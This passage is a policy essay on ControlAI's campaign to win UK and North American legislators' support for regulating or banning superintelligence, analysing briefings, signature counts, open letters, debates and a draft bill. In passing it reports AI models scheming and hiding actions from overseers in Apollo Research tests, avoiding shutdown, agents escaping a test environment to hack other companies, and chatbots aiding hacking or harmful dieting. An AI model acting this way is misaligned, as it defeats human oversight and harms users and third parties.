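For evidence of loss of control, she uses an experiment by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. Apollo found that some leading models could scheme, meaning that they pursued a goal while hiding what they were doing from the people in charge. Apollo has a video of the main results that lasts under two minutes, and The Times reported the work under a headline about ChatGPT trying to avoid being shut down. García Martínez brings press articles to meetings, and politicians often ask to keep them. The researchers had designed the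 situations to give the models a reason to scheme, so the results show that some models can scheme but are weak evidence of how often they would. A politician may easily miss that distinction in a short video.

Finally, she asks the politician to support the campaign statement. She learned to mention this request earlier in the briefing after a politician interrupted her to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" People lose interest if they expect to hear about a vast problem without being told how they can help.

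She also tries to make the case easy to repeat, because politicians who sign will have to explain their decision to constituents and colleagues. She avoids jargon and gives every party the same message. Party made less difference to the meetings than she had expected, and less than a politician's personal ties to technology, such as training in computer science, earlier work on technology law or a child who worked in the industry.

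Some of García Martínez's advice is about manners. An MP once offered her and a colleague coffee when the queue was long and the meeting was already late. She declined, but her colleague accepted. The colleague told her afterwards that advocates who have time only for their talking points look as though they want to make a sale and leave.

### The objections she met

Some politicians suspected that technology executives exaggerate AI's power to attract investment. García Martínez called this a fair concern, but replied that Hinton had left Google to speak about the dangers and that some employees of AI companies had been willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak publicly. These examples are a good answer to the claim that the warnings are all marketing, because they show that some of the people giving them are sincere, but they don't show that the warnings are correct.

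One politician was confident that a company's board would stop its AI if it posed an unacceptable risk. García Martínez suggests asking people who believe this whether boards always prevent harm, and most would concede that they don't. That concession removes an excuse for ignoring the subject, but a politician would still need a reason to think Parliament would do better.

Other people had tried a chatbot and were not impressed. An aide told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" She found it hard to argue people out of this view, and joked that one robot doing a backflip persuades people better than any polished pitch. Real examples of worrying AI behaviour helped a little.

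Some thought regulation hopeless because governments had failed even to remove videos of suicides from the internet. She argued that this failure was a reason to act before a technology is released, since nobody can uninvent it afterward. That is a good reason to act early, but it does not show that a government that failed to remove videos can manage the harder task of regulating a technology before its release.

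China also came up, and García Martínez answered that racing to develop a technology nobody understands is neither desirable nor inevitable. A politician could accept that and still wonder what to do if China raced anyway. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, has since given a fuller reply in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, arguing that any American ban must come with agreements to stop development everywhere. That condition makes the policy more coherent, though much harder to achieve.

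### What the signatories signed

Legislators have signed ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, even though staff and MPs told ControlAI early on that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". They were willing to sign partly because of how the statement uses the word. Signers report that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Because this is a claim about what other people have said, it is true whether or not AI is dangerous.

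The signatories make one strong claim of their own, that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". They also praise specialised AI for its benefits to science, medicine and public services. They ask the UK to deliver on "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". Labour had made that promise before the campaign began, so Labour members who signed were asking their own government to keep it.

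The text that politicians signed did not call for a ban on superintelligence. A politician could sign it because they thought superintelligence should be illegal, or because they thought companies should have to test their models and report the results, which is the safeguards coalition's position. ControlAI itself wants prohibition, and in 2025 García Martínez told a reader that the regulator it proposed would have the power to forbid the development of superintelligence. Some signatories probably heard about this goal in their briefings.

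ControlAI offers the public a stronger text than the one legislators sign, in which they ask only for regulation. People who sign ControlAI's *Sign our open statement* say that experts have warned that "AI threatens human extinction", and they call on their government to introduce rules "to prevent the development of dangerous AI models".

ControlAI's count of its supporters can obscure this difference. On its web page *Superintelligent AI*, which opens with a call to prohibit superintelligence, ControlAI writes that over 125 British lawmakers support its campaign on preventing extinction. Readers could reasonably conclude that all of these lawmakers want a ban.

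A later letter gives a better idea of how many do. On 11 September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a bill against superintelligence, and the government declined (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Even if all of them had also signed the statement, they would make up about three quarters of the 93 signatories it had in the UK Parliament in May. That would be a high proportion, which suggests the original signatures reflected real support, but the other signatories may not have wanted to go further, may have been undecided, or may have missed the letter.

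### From signature to speech

ControlAI hopes that signatories will speak up on their own. In December 2025 some MPs called for a prohibition in debates and newspaper articles, and in January 2026 peers raised the threat in two House of Lords debates, one of them about an international moratorium. lgonza counts 20 public statements on extinction risk that followed from the briefings. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* that by July 2026 Baroness Berger, a former Labour MP who had signed, was leading the push for that formal recognition.

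Some signatories went further than the text they signed. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath urged Britain to lead efforts towards an international moratorium. He built his case much as García Martínez builds hers, by citing Amodei, the head of MI5, the AI Security Institute and Hassabis. A legislator who learned the argument as a list of authorities can repeat that list without having to defend the technical claims.

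Fewer legislators take each further step. In March 2026, eleven MPs sponsored an amendment that would let ministers shut down AI systems in an emergency. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), Alex Sobel, a signatory, had drafted the amendment with ControlAI's help, and in September he introduced the bill that ControlAI had written to impose a ban.

### Did support accelerate?

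García Martínez divides the campaign's growth into three phases. The first supporters were the hardest to win, because they took the greatest reputational risk. Numbers then rose steadily from about 10 to around 40 or 50 as she gave more briefings. After that, each new signature took less effort because supporters introduced colleagues, constituents wrote in, and MPs found it easier to join once people they trusted had done so. She wrote that by early 2026 the message was spreading "faster and faster".

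The totals that ControlAI published during the campaign allow a rough check. In May 2025, García Martínez reported that one in three of the legislators she had met had signed, which implies about 24 signatories. ControlAI (2025) announced its 90th supporter in November. Hersey (2025) reported in *More than 100 UK lawmakers call for AI regulation* on 9 December that the total had passed 100.

| Date | Signatories | New signatories per month since the previous date |
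|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | About 24 | About 4 |
| 11 November 2025 | 90 | About 11 |
| 9 December 2025 | Just over 100 | About 11 |
| 5 May 2026 | 125 | About 5 |

As García Martínez says, the pace of signing rose sharply after the spring of 2025, and the total passed 40 to 50 during that period. The pace then fell by about half instead of continuing to accelerate, and in August 2026 ControlAI was still giving the total as "over 125". ControlAI may have run short of easily persuaded politicians, or its staff may have turned to amendments and bills.

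It is also unclear how much the number of supporters contributed to the earlier rise. García Martínez says that sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI development made politicians more receptive during those months. All these influences grew together, so a list of totals cannot show how much each one contributed.

lgonza reports that about 48.5% of politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. ControlAI had held a little over 160 meetings by then, so meetings would account for roughly 80 signatures at most. More than 40 of the 125 signatories must therefore have signed by email or before their meeting began. lgonza attributes only five to 10 signatures to constituents' emails, so colleagues may well have recruited many of the others, which fits García Martínez's account of supporters bringing in their friends.

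The rise from one in three to almost one in two is harder to interpret. The May 2025 figure covers everyone García Martínez had met, while the later one excludes people who already supported the campaign. Some people she met early may also have taken months to decide.

### A comparison with eight campaigns

To find out whether 125 signatures was a good result, lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. They chose well-known and fairly successful ones that differed in method, size and subject.

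| Campaign and launch year | Supporters | Period | Supporters per year | What supporters did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, 2024 | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | 94 | Signed a statement |
| Zero Hour, 2020 | 246 parliamentarians | 5.5 years | 45 | Backed a climate bill |
| People's Pledge, 2011 | 87 MPs | 12 months | 87 | Backed a referendum on EU membership |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, 2005 | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 | Signed a parliamentary motion |
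| Conservative Environment Network, 2010 | 80, after a peak above 130 | 15 years | 5 | Joined a caucus |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group, 2022 | About 50 MPs | 3 years | 17 | Signed open letters |
| Results UK, 1986 | Over 375 parliamentarians | 40 years | 9 | Joined cross-party groups |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign pledge, 2025 | 1,152 local councillors | 2 months | Not comparable | Signed an online pledge |
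| Greenpeace's Climate Vote, 2023 | 223,737 voters | 12 months | Not comparable | Promised to vote on climate |

lgonza concludes that ControlAI was among the fastest of these campaigns and had the fewest advantages. The others had insiders as founders, celebrity supporters, public opinion on their side or decades of contacts. Boris Johnson signed the People's Pledge within 10 days of its launch, and Zero Hour began after Parliament had already declared a climate emergency. When ControlAI began, the only sitting legislator lgonza could find who had signed a statement about extinction from AI was Ted Lieu, a member of the US House.

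The authors disclose a conflict of interest. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and has some ControlAI staff among its founders and members. ControlAI supplied data and commented on a draft, and the authors recommend that donors give it more money. They published their figures and invited criticism, so readers can test the conclusion.

The comparison holds only in part, because ControlAI's total includes peers and members of devolved legislatures, whereas the People's Pledge counted only MPs. About 46 of ControlAI's signatories were MPs, or about 35 a year. Zero Hour recruited MPs at the same rate (192 in five and a half years), and the People's Pledge recruited them more than twice as fast.

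The signature rate also depends on the start date used. lgonza dates the launch to December 2024 and ControlAI to November, but García Martínez wrote that briefings began in September 2024 and became systematic in November. Counting from September lowers the rate from 94 signatures a year to 75.

lgonza also ranks ControlAI ahead of Zero Hour on efficiency, with about 31 signatures a year for each parliamentary adviser. But lgonza estimates that Zero Hour had one or two such staff, so its 45 signatures a year come to between 22 and 45 each. These estimates are too rough for a ranking, and they leave out Zero Hour's volunteers.

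A signature also means something different in each campaign. MPs who sign a parliamentary motion add their names to a list, which lgonza considers a small commitment. Supporters of Zero Hour's bill endorsed a specific law. ControlAI's signatories took a risk by associating themselves with talk of extinction, but they asked for something the government had already promised, an advantage missing from lgonza's comparison. The risk shrank as the list grew, and the 120th signatory could point to former ministers from both main parties who had already signed.

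The comparison shows that three people without contacts could recruit legislators to an unfamiliar cause about as quickly as some well-established campaigns. It is weak evidence of whether they will change the law. The Big Ask led to the Climate Change Act of 2008 and the People's Pledge contributed to the Brexit referendum, while ControlAI's record so far consists of debates, an amendment and a bill.

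### Would they have signed anyway?

ControlAI has briefed over 150 of the roughly 1,400 legislators in the UK, or about 11%. The chance that a randomly chosen legislator will sign after a briefing is

*P*(sign) = *P*(accept a meeting) × *P*(sign, given a meeting) ≈ 0.11 × 0.485 ≈ 0.05.

The well-known figure of one in two applies only to people who agreed to meet with an unknown nonprofit for 45 minutes. They were probably more worried or curious about AI than those who ignored the emails, so a donor who paid for twice as many meetings probably wouldn't get twice as many signatures.

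Some of the signatories were already interested in the subject. Viscount Camrose had been minister for AI, and Stuart Russell's testimony had alarmed Lord Griffiths of Burry Port in 2023. A briefing may have given such people an occasion to act on an opinion they already held rather than changed their minds, though that can still be valuable to a campaign.

Without a control group, nobody can say how large the briefings' effect was. ControlAI could have randomly chosen which politicians to approach first and then compared them with those still waiting. lgonza admits that the effect is hard to assess, but argues that ControlAI must have been the major cause because only British legislators spoke out in such numbers. Britain had also hosted the first international summit on AI safety and set up the AI Security Institute, though, so its politicians may have been readier to listen.

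García Martínez warns that British politicians rarely tell visitors that a meeting wasted their time, so she ignores compliments and looks for actions, such as an introduction to a colleague or an offer to host an event. Her favourite measure is the signature, which is better evidence than praise because it is public. But ControlAI asks signatories for little more than a quick email, and a busy politician might send one to end a meeting pleasantly. Speeches and sponsored amendments are stronger evidence because they take more work.

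One reader of García Martínez's first account argued that if she could use fear to move officials to act so easily, lobbyists with something pleasant to offer should be able to move more of them, and further. Another reader replied that this would be true only if politicians followed whoever reached them first. ControlAI's figures cannot settle the disagreement because they do not show how many signatories later heard the opposing case and kept their opinion.

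### Canada and the United States

ControlAI has repeated the method abroad. In Canada, lgonza reports, one staff member met 100 legislators in about nine months. Parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed, which ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* attributes to its work. In a post signed Andrea (2026), Miotti wrote that the witnesses included himself, Connor Leahy (who directs ControlAI's American work), and leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Life Institute. Unlike a private briefing, a hearing gives campaigners an official platform and a public record. It may also have helped that the Canadian staff could point to dozens of British politicians who had already signed.

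By August 2026 the organisation had over 30 Canadian supporters. lgonza describes a new Canadian campaign that calls for prohibition, so some of these supporters may have endorsed a stronger demand than the British signatories did. If so, adding the two totals would be misleading.

In the United States, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff briefed 18 members of Congress and aides in more than 90 offices over about nine months. In Britain, nine in 10 of García Martínez's introductory briefings were with the politician in person, but in Congress an outsider usually has to get past the aides first. A briefing in Washington is therefore often only a first step, after which an aide must persuade someone else, and it should not count the same as a meeting with a legislator.

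ControlAI now reports that it has briefed over 100 members of Congress and staff, without giving separate figures. It claims to have briefed more than 400 lawmakers across Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States. It asks American lawmakers for more than it first asked of British ones. It has sought a global prohibition from the outset, along with a draft bill that Miotti says it has shared with offices in both parties. Its page on the American campaign gives the number of briefings but not the number of members of Congress who agreed.

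## What endorsements do for a coalition

ControlAI's advisers show politicians who else is worried about AI, and other campaigners publish open letters to do the same. How much weight a legislator should give an endorsement depends on what the signatory knows, what they lost by signing and what they stand to gain. It also depends on what they signed, because the demands in the main documents differ.

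### Three documents, three requests

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, the one-sentence statement that García Martínez quotes in her briefings. It calls "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority. According to the short introduction, people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. The organisers wanted those who took the risks seriously to know how many others did.

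Besides the company heads, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists as signatories the people who wrote the standard textbook on AI and professors from Chinese universities. No leader of Meta had signed. The one-sentence statement proposes no policy, so people who disagree about policy could all sign it. Altman signed and went on building more powerful models. Stuart Russell signed too, and on ControlAI's website he calls it "completely unacceptable" to proceed towards superintelligence without a concrete plan to control it.

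The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025, makes a much stronger demand. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". By July 2026 it had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The signatories again include Hinton and Bengio, but also Steve Bannon, Prince Harry, evangelical leaders and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who once chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The Future of Life Institute says seven former members of Congress also signed.

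Russell told Hardin's organisation that this was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. But the text uses the word "prohibition" and doesn't specify who decides when scientists have reached a consensus. One signatory could expect the prohibition to last three years while another expects it to be permanent.

Employees of the leading AI companies released the third document, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into other companies. The employees warn that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than anyone's capacity to understand or control the results. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of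 automated AI development". The blogger thezvi reproduces the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

| Document | Main claim | Request | What a signatory may still oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, May 2023 | The risk of extinction deserves global priority | No specific policy | Any particular law |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Companies should not rush to superintelligence | A prohibition until two conditions hold | A permanent ban, or limits on other AI |
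| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | AI progress may outrun human control | Tools that would make a coordinated slowdown possible | Slowing down now |

Signing one of these does not imply support for another. Amodei signed the first and the third, but he rejects a pause. Miotti wants a prohibition and thinks slowing down would do nothing to reduce the threat of extinction. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the employees, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The employees had asked for the means to slow AI development, but CNN's headline, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), could easily have led a legislator to think they wanted it slowed now.

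Even one organisation's statements can ask for different things in different countries. ControlAI's British statement asks for binding regulation, while its Canadian statement asks Canada to negotiate an international regime "to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI". A single signature can also represent a whole party group, as when one Canadian MP signed on behalf of all Bloc Québécois MPs.

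People who draft such texts have to weaken the wording to get more signatures. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the employees' letter, which never mentions extinction, played down the danger. He argued that experts disagree over whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2 to 20% or above 90%, and that the authorities would close a bridge at once if engineers disagreed in the same way about its chance of collapse. thezvi would also have preferred stronger wording, but defends the ambiguity because it let people sign without endorsing a particular view of the risk. Because of that ambiguity, a legislator can't tell from a signature how large the signatory thinks the risk is.

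### What endorsers know and what they risk

Eminent scientists can judge the technical argument better than any legislator. They risk their reputation among other scientists when they endorse it, and they probably risked more in 2023, when fewer had spoken out. Most stand to gain something modest, such as attention or grants for safety research, but some also work for AI companies. The Center for AI Safety's website lists Amodei and Hassabis as "AI Scientists", which is accurate, although both run AI companies. ControlAI's website lists Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center, as an adviser to xAI and Scale, two other AI companies.

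Company leaders have seen systems that outside scientists have not. They also have by far the largest interest, because a warning can affect their share price and the rules they will have to obey. They give up little by signing a statement that commits them to nothing, but it makes some later arguments harder. An executive who has called preventing extinction a global priority can't easily tell a committee that the risk is ridiculous.

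Employees may also know about unreleased systems, and they can lose their jobs if they criticise their employers. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) recorded 1,134 signatories on the first day of the letter of the same name, 267 of them anonymous. Signing soon became safer, because both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Andrew Trask used staff numbers from LinkedIn to estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed by the evening of the first day (quoted by thezvi). These figures do not measure opinion inside the companies, because the other employees may have disagreed, kept quiet or not yet heard of the letter. By his estimates, Anthropic supplied about half the names, and its business already depends partly on a reputation for caution.

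Some employees speak more plainly on their own. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* quotes Evan Hubinger, who works on the alignment of Anthropic's models, putting the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade above 10%. That is a much stronger statement than the letter, but it commits only Hubinger.

Politicians usually know less about AI than other endorsers do. By endorsing, they risk ridicule and annoying their party leaders, but they may gain publicity or please worried constituents. Their colleagues learn little about machine learning from the endorsement, but they do learn that someone in the same job thought it safe to take this position in public.

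### Do executives exaggerate the danger?

The day the 2023 statement appeared, the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked whether the warning was a marketing ploy. The suspicion is that executives warn of extinction either to attract investors, who want to own anything that powerful, or to bring about rules that they can afford and smaller competitors can't.

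The first version, that talk of extinction is simply good advertising, does not easily explain why Meta's leaders stayed off the list in 2023, since Meta was building the same kind of technology and had the same investors to impress. However, Meta was then giving its models away for anyone to modify, so it had a commercial reason to play the danger down. Legislators therefore have reason to discount both the warnings and the reassurances of people who sell AI.

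Many endorsers remain after that discount. Martin Hellman, an emeritus professor who helped invent modern cryptography, had no AI company to promote when he signed the 2023 statement, and neither did Mullen when he signed the 2025 one. But neither man is an AI specialist, and each may have relied on people who are. Hinton, Bengio and Russell are better witnesses because they have both expertise and independence. Hinton had left Google before he signed, and Bengio and Russell signed as university professors. Hype by executives can't explain why these three are worried, though they may still be wrong, as LeCun and Chollet think.

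Other people have accepted a loss to speak out. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. Jacob Coxon gave a warning when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, says on ControlAI's website that AI companies "aren't on track to solve critical safety problems". Such cases are better evidence that these people are sincere than that AI is dangerous, partly because people who already feared AI were more likely to take safety jobs.

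The second version, about rules, fits "Pacing the Frontier" better than the 2023 sentence, which proposes no rule that could favour anyone. "Pacing the Frontier" could lead to such a rule, since a company that is ahead when governments limit the pace might stay ahead. But its signatories also have an honest reason to want the government involved. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that each company might prefer that all of them slow down rather than race, but each does better for itself by racing whatever the others do. All of them therefore race unless somebody can enforce an agreement. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed, pointed out that competitors who made such an agreement privately could also break antitrust law.

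An executive can therefore fear superintelligence and keep building it without being a hypocrite, though the reasoning is also convenient. Altman has done a little more than sign. He said the July security breach forced OpenAI to pause training its own models, which is costly. But OpenAI's agents had just attacked another business, which gave the company reasons to pause unrelated to extinction.

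In an open letter that Mondaq describes, the Labour MP Darren Jones argued that governments must step in whether or not the warnings are genuine. This is a persuasive case for investigating the companies, since either the public is in danger or the companies are frightening people for profit. But the remedy would differ, because lies about a technology are not a reason to ban it.

### Whom legislators follow

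Endorsements from scientists and insiders help legislators judge whether the danger is real, but to decide how to vote, legislators often look to each other. For *Congressmen's Voting Decisions*, the political scientist John Kingdon interviewed a sample of members of the House of Representatives in 1969. He asked about particular votes that were imminent or had just taken place, rather than about voting in general, and reconstructed the steps that led each member to a decision. He then compared the influence of constituents, colleagues, party and committee leaders, interest groups, the administration, staff and the media. In his account, members first check whether the people they normally heed agree. If they do, the decision is easy; otherwise, members have to work out whose opinion matters most.

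Matthews and Stimson (1975) argue in *Yeas and nays* that members rely mainly on colleagues to decide how to vote. Members vote on far more subjects than they can study, so on an unfamiliar one they look for a colleague who knows more about it and shares their general outlook. By following that colleague, they hope to vote as they would have if they had studied the subject themselves.

A useful guide therefore has to be both knowledgeable and politically friendly. Most British politicians can find somebody on ControlAI's list of supporters who meets both requirements to some extent. Conservatives can look to Viscount Camrose, the former minister for AI, and Labour members to Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary. The list runs from John McDonnell on the left of the Labour Party to Sir Desmond Swayne on the right of the Conservatives, and it includes Liberal Democrats, Greens,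 Scottish and Welsh nationalists and two bishops.

The peers on the list never face an election, so they risk less by signing, and an MP can learn less from their signatures about how voters would react. But many of them have held high office. According to Stan, the September 2026 letter asking the prime minister to support a ban was signed by 15 former ministers and by Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service. Serving ministers could not have signed without leaving the government, because by convention they support its policy in public.

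High office does not make anyone an authority on AI. In a commentary for RUSI, a defence think tank, a retiring peer who had seen secret information on the effects of nuclear war called superintelligence a threat "analogous in scale" to it. He could speak from experience about nuclear war, but for the danger of superintelligence he cited leading AI scientists and company heads. A legislator who counts his warning as well as theirs may therefore be counting the same evidence twice.

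Legislators who follow a colleague's signature may also not realise that the colleague has different aims. Baroness Berger told Ahmed that success would mean formally recognising superintelligence as a security threat, with guardrails, but also "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI. An MP who followed her lead but wanted less AI development of every kind would disagree with her about that investment.

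Kingdon, Matthews and Stimson described votes in Congress half a century ago, and the theory needs some adjustment. In the House of Commons, party whips tell members how to vote on most bills, so a trusted colleague has more influence over whether an MP signs a statement than over whether its proposals become law. In the US Senate too, party lines or leaders' instructions settle many major votes, but senators sometimes need cues from colleagues on the less divisive business that makes up most of their work (Box-Steffensmeier et al., 2015). *Voting Cues in Two State Legislatures* (1985) applied Kingdon's model in interviews with 288 legislators in Oklahoma and Kansas, who most often named their own values as the influence on their decisions. People may not notice or admit that they followed somebody else, which is one reason researchers have since turned to experiments.

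*Cue-Taking in Congress* (Box-Steffensmeier, Christenson and Craig, 2019) studies a different stage of lawmaking, one closer to what AI campaigners do. Members of Congress send each other "Dear Colleague" letters to recruit support for their bills, and often mention which interest groups are in favour. The paper found that endorsements from well-connected groups were a strong cue for members with little information early in a bill's life, and helped the bill gain cosponsors. A former minister's signature gave ControlAI some of the standing that an established group already has.

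American state legislators have also begun to act as cue-givers. In a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state laws on AI safety wrote that coordinated pacing is probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Colleagues in other states have reason to listen to them because they have passed bills themselves. But the sponsors asked AI companies to work together, whereas the companies' employees had asked the government for help because no company wanted to slow down alone.

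### Endorsements for lighter rules

The light-touch coalition also recruits endorsers. In 2024, while California's legislature was considering SB 1047, the start-up investor Y Combinator organised a letter against the bill from more than 100 founders. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor whose work helped start the modern boom in AI, argued that the bill would harm academic research and small developers. Nancy Pelosi, a former Speaker of the House, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed".

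These people had interests too. The founders would have saved money if the bill failed. Li had her own start-up, and Andreessen Horowitz was one of its investors. Pelosi represented San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. She is not an AI specialist, and as Matthews and Stimson would have predicted, she cited in her statement the concerns of Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee.

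The founders' interests don't make them wrong. They know what a rule would cost a ten-person company, which Hinton and Bengio do not. But running a small software company doesn't help them judge whether anyone can control a superintelligence, so a legislator might reasonably trust each group on its own subject.

Marc Andreessen, the co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, goes beyond compliance costs. California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI* quotes his 2023 manifesto, in which he claims that attempts to slow AI down "will cost lives". This argument has moral weight, because if AI can cure diseases, people will die while they wait for it. But Andreessen invests in AI companies, so his claim deserves the same skepticism as an AI executive's warning of extinction.

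In July 2026, supporters of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, published an open letter in which they appealed to the tradition of open-source software. Willison (2026) noticed that Anthropic had not signed. A legislator might have concluded that the company wanted to ban open-weight models. Three days later, Anthropic published its own position. It warned that people could misuse AI models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, but said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

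## What legislators are asked to do, from a signature to a ban

A legislator can sign a statement in a few minutes and never mention it again, so campaigners treat a signature as the first of several requests. They then ask for a speech, an amendment to a government bill, a bill of the legislator's own and, hardest of all, a vote against the party. Each step takes more of the legislator's time and is more likely to annoy party leaders. In Britain, ControlAI and its allies have got as far as a bill. In the United States, supporters of milder rules have won laws in two states, while supporters of a ban have found sponsors in Congress but have not yet had a vote.

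### Speeches in Parliament

On 10 December 2025, Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, opened a debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, where MPs debate subjects without voting on them. According to Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety* (2025), he thanked two people from PauseAI for their help and urged every MP to read the group's briefing. He divided his subject into "the good, the bad and the potential end of the world". The good included AI that reads medical scans, and the bad included a hacking campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group had Claude do 80 to 90% of the work. Danny Chambers, a Liberal Democrat, intervened to ask about chatbots that tell people with eating disorders how to lose more weight. The motion was only that the House "has considered AI safety", so it required no decision from MPs, though a minister had to reply.

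Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, asked for much more in a House of Lords debate on 8 January 2026. He wanted the government to publicly recognise that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international ban. He thanked ControlAI for its help with the speech. The transcript (Parallel Parliament, 2026) contains other arguments familiar from García Martínez's briefings. Baroness Foster said that AI systems are "grown", and Lord Goldsmith quoted Amodei's guess of 3%.

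Some speakers did not want what Fairfax wanted. Baroness Kidron worried that Britain was coming to depend on American technology it could neither inspect nor replace. Lord Colgrain, a Conservative, complained that businesses could not plan because the government had delayed its promised regulation. Baroness Bennett, a Green, was sceptical about human-level AI and spoke mostly about power cuts and flood warnings.

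Lord Hunt, who also thanked ControlAI, opened a second debate on 29 January by asking about plans for an international moratorium on superintelligence. To show that a country can make rules before it needs them, he used an example from Baroness Harding. In the 1980s, a committee under Baroness Warnock proposed a 14-day limit for experiments on human embryos, when nobody could keep an embryo alive for more than two days. It's a good example of acting early, but a 14-day limit is easier to apply than a moratorium on superintelligence, for which there is no agreed test.

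In the replies on Parallel Parliament (2026), Lord Strasburger called a moratorium and binding international regulation "our only hope", and the Bishop of Hereford also wanted a moratorium. Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible while Donald Trump was president, and proposed that companies report their research to the government. Lord Tarassenko thought a moratorium unenforceable. He preferred an ethics commission and a consultation on whether companies should be legally required to give the AI Security Institute access to their models. The institute could test them only by voluntary agreement. Lord Stevenson, a Labour peer, hoped the government had no plan to suppress superintelligence.

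Ministers conceded little. A week before the Westminster Hall debate, Narayan said in a written answer that the Institute's role was to build an evidence base on the risks, according to Parallel Parliament. Five days after Hunt's debate, Lord Leong also pointed to the Institute and, like Narayan, said there was "considerable debate" about superintelligence, in reply to Baroness Berger (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He did acknowledge that some experts expected AI to exceed human abilities by 2030.

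In May 2026, an MP asked for enforceable standards in place of voluntary commitments. According to Westminster Brief, the minister answered that AI was already regulated where people use it, and that a new act gave the government powers over unregulated chatbots. Westminster Brief also reports that in July a minister told the Lords the government was bringing forward a "regulation for growth Bill". The speeches had led ministers to state their positions publicly, but had not produced the binding law on the most powerful AI that Labour had promised.

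### An amendment: NC12

An amendment requires its sponsor to say exactly what the law should be. It also has an advantage over a backbencher's own bill, because it attaches to a bill the government has already found time for. In March 2026, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed New Clause 12 (NC12) to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The clause would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in Britain as a last resort in an AI emergency. Goldsmith had asked in January whether data centres should have emergency shutdown mechanisms, as nuclear power plants do.

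ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* suggests that the clause, NC12, could become the first law anywhere to define superintelligence. The definition covers systems that can, without human help, compromise national security, escape human oversight and upset international stability. But a legislator could support NC12 without expecting such a system, since a minister might want the same shutdown power during a serious cyberattack. It would stop only what was running in Britain, so it would do little about a system that had already copied itself abroad.

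A backbench amendment can pass only if the government accepts it or enough members of the governing party rebel to defeat the government. ControlAI does not report a vote on the clause or a concession from ministers. Sobel introduced a bill six months later, and ControlAI's draft of it includes a similar emergency power.

### Sobel's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September 2026. ControlAI had written it with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. In his speech, quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, Sobel compared an uncontrolled superintelligence to "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres".

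The definition does not mention intelligence. In the draft published as ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a superintelligence is an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise, evade or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This spares a court from having to compare a machine's intelligence with a person's. But nobody could safely wait to see whether a system could defeat the army, so the draft also restricts what might lead to one:

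- The Home Secretary would monitor computing power through a register of large suppliers, who would have to record their customers.
- Developers would have to take precautions against significant improvements in four abilities: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons.
- Automated AI research would be a crime if the systems helped to set its direction and nobody had approved that direction before each stage.

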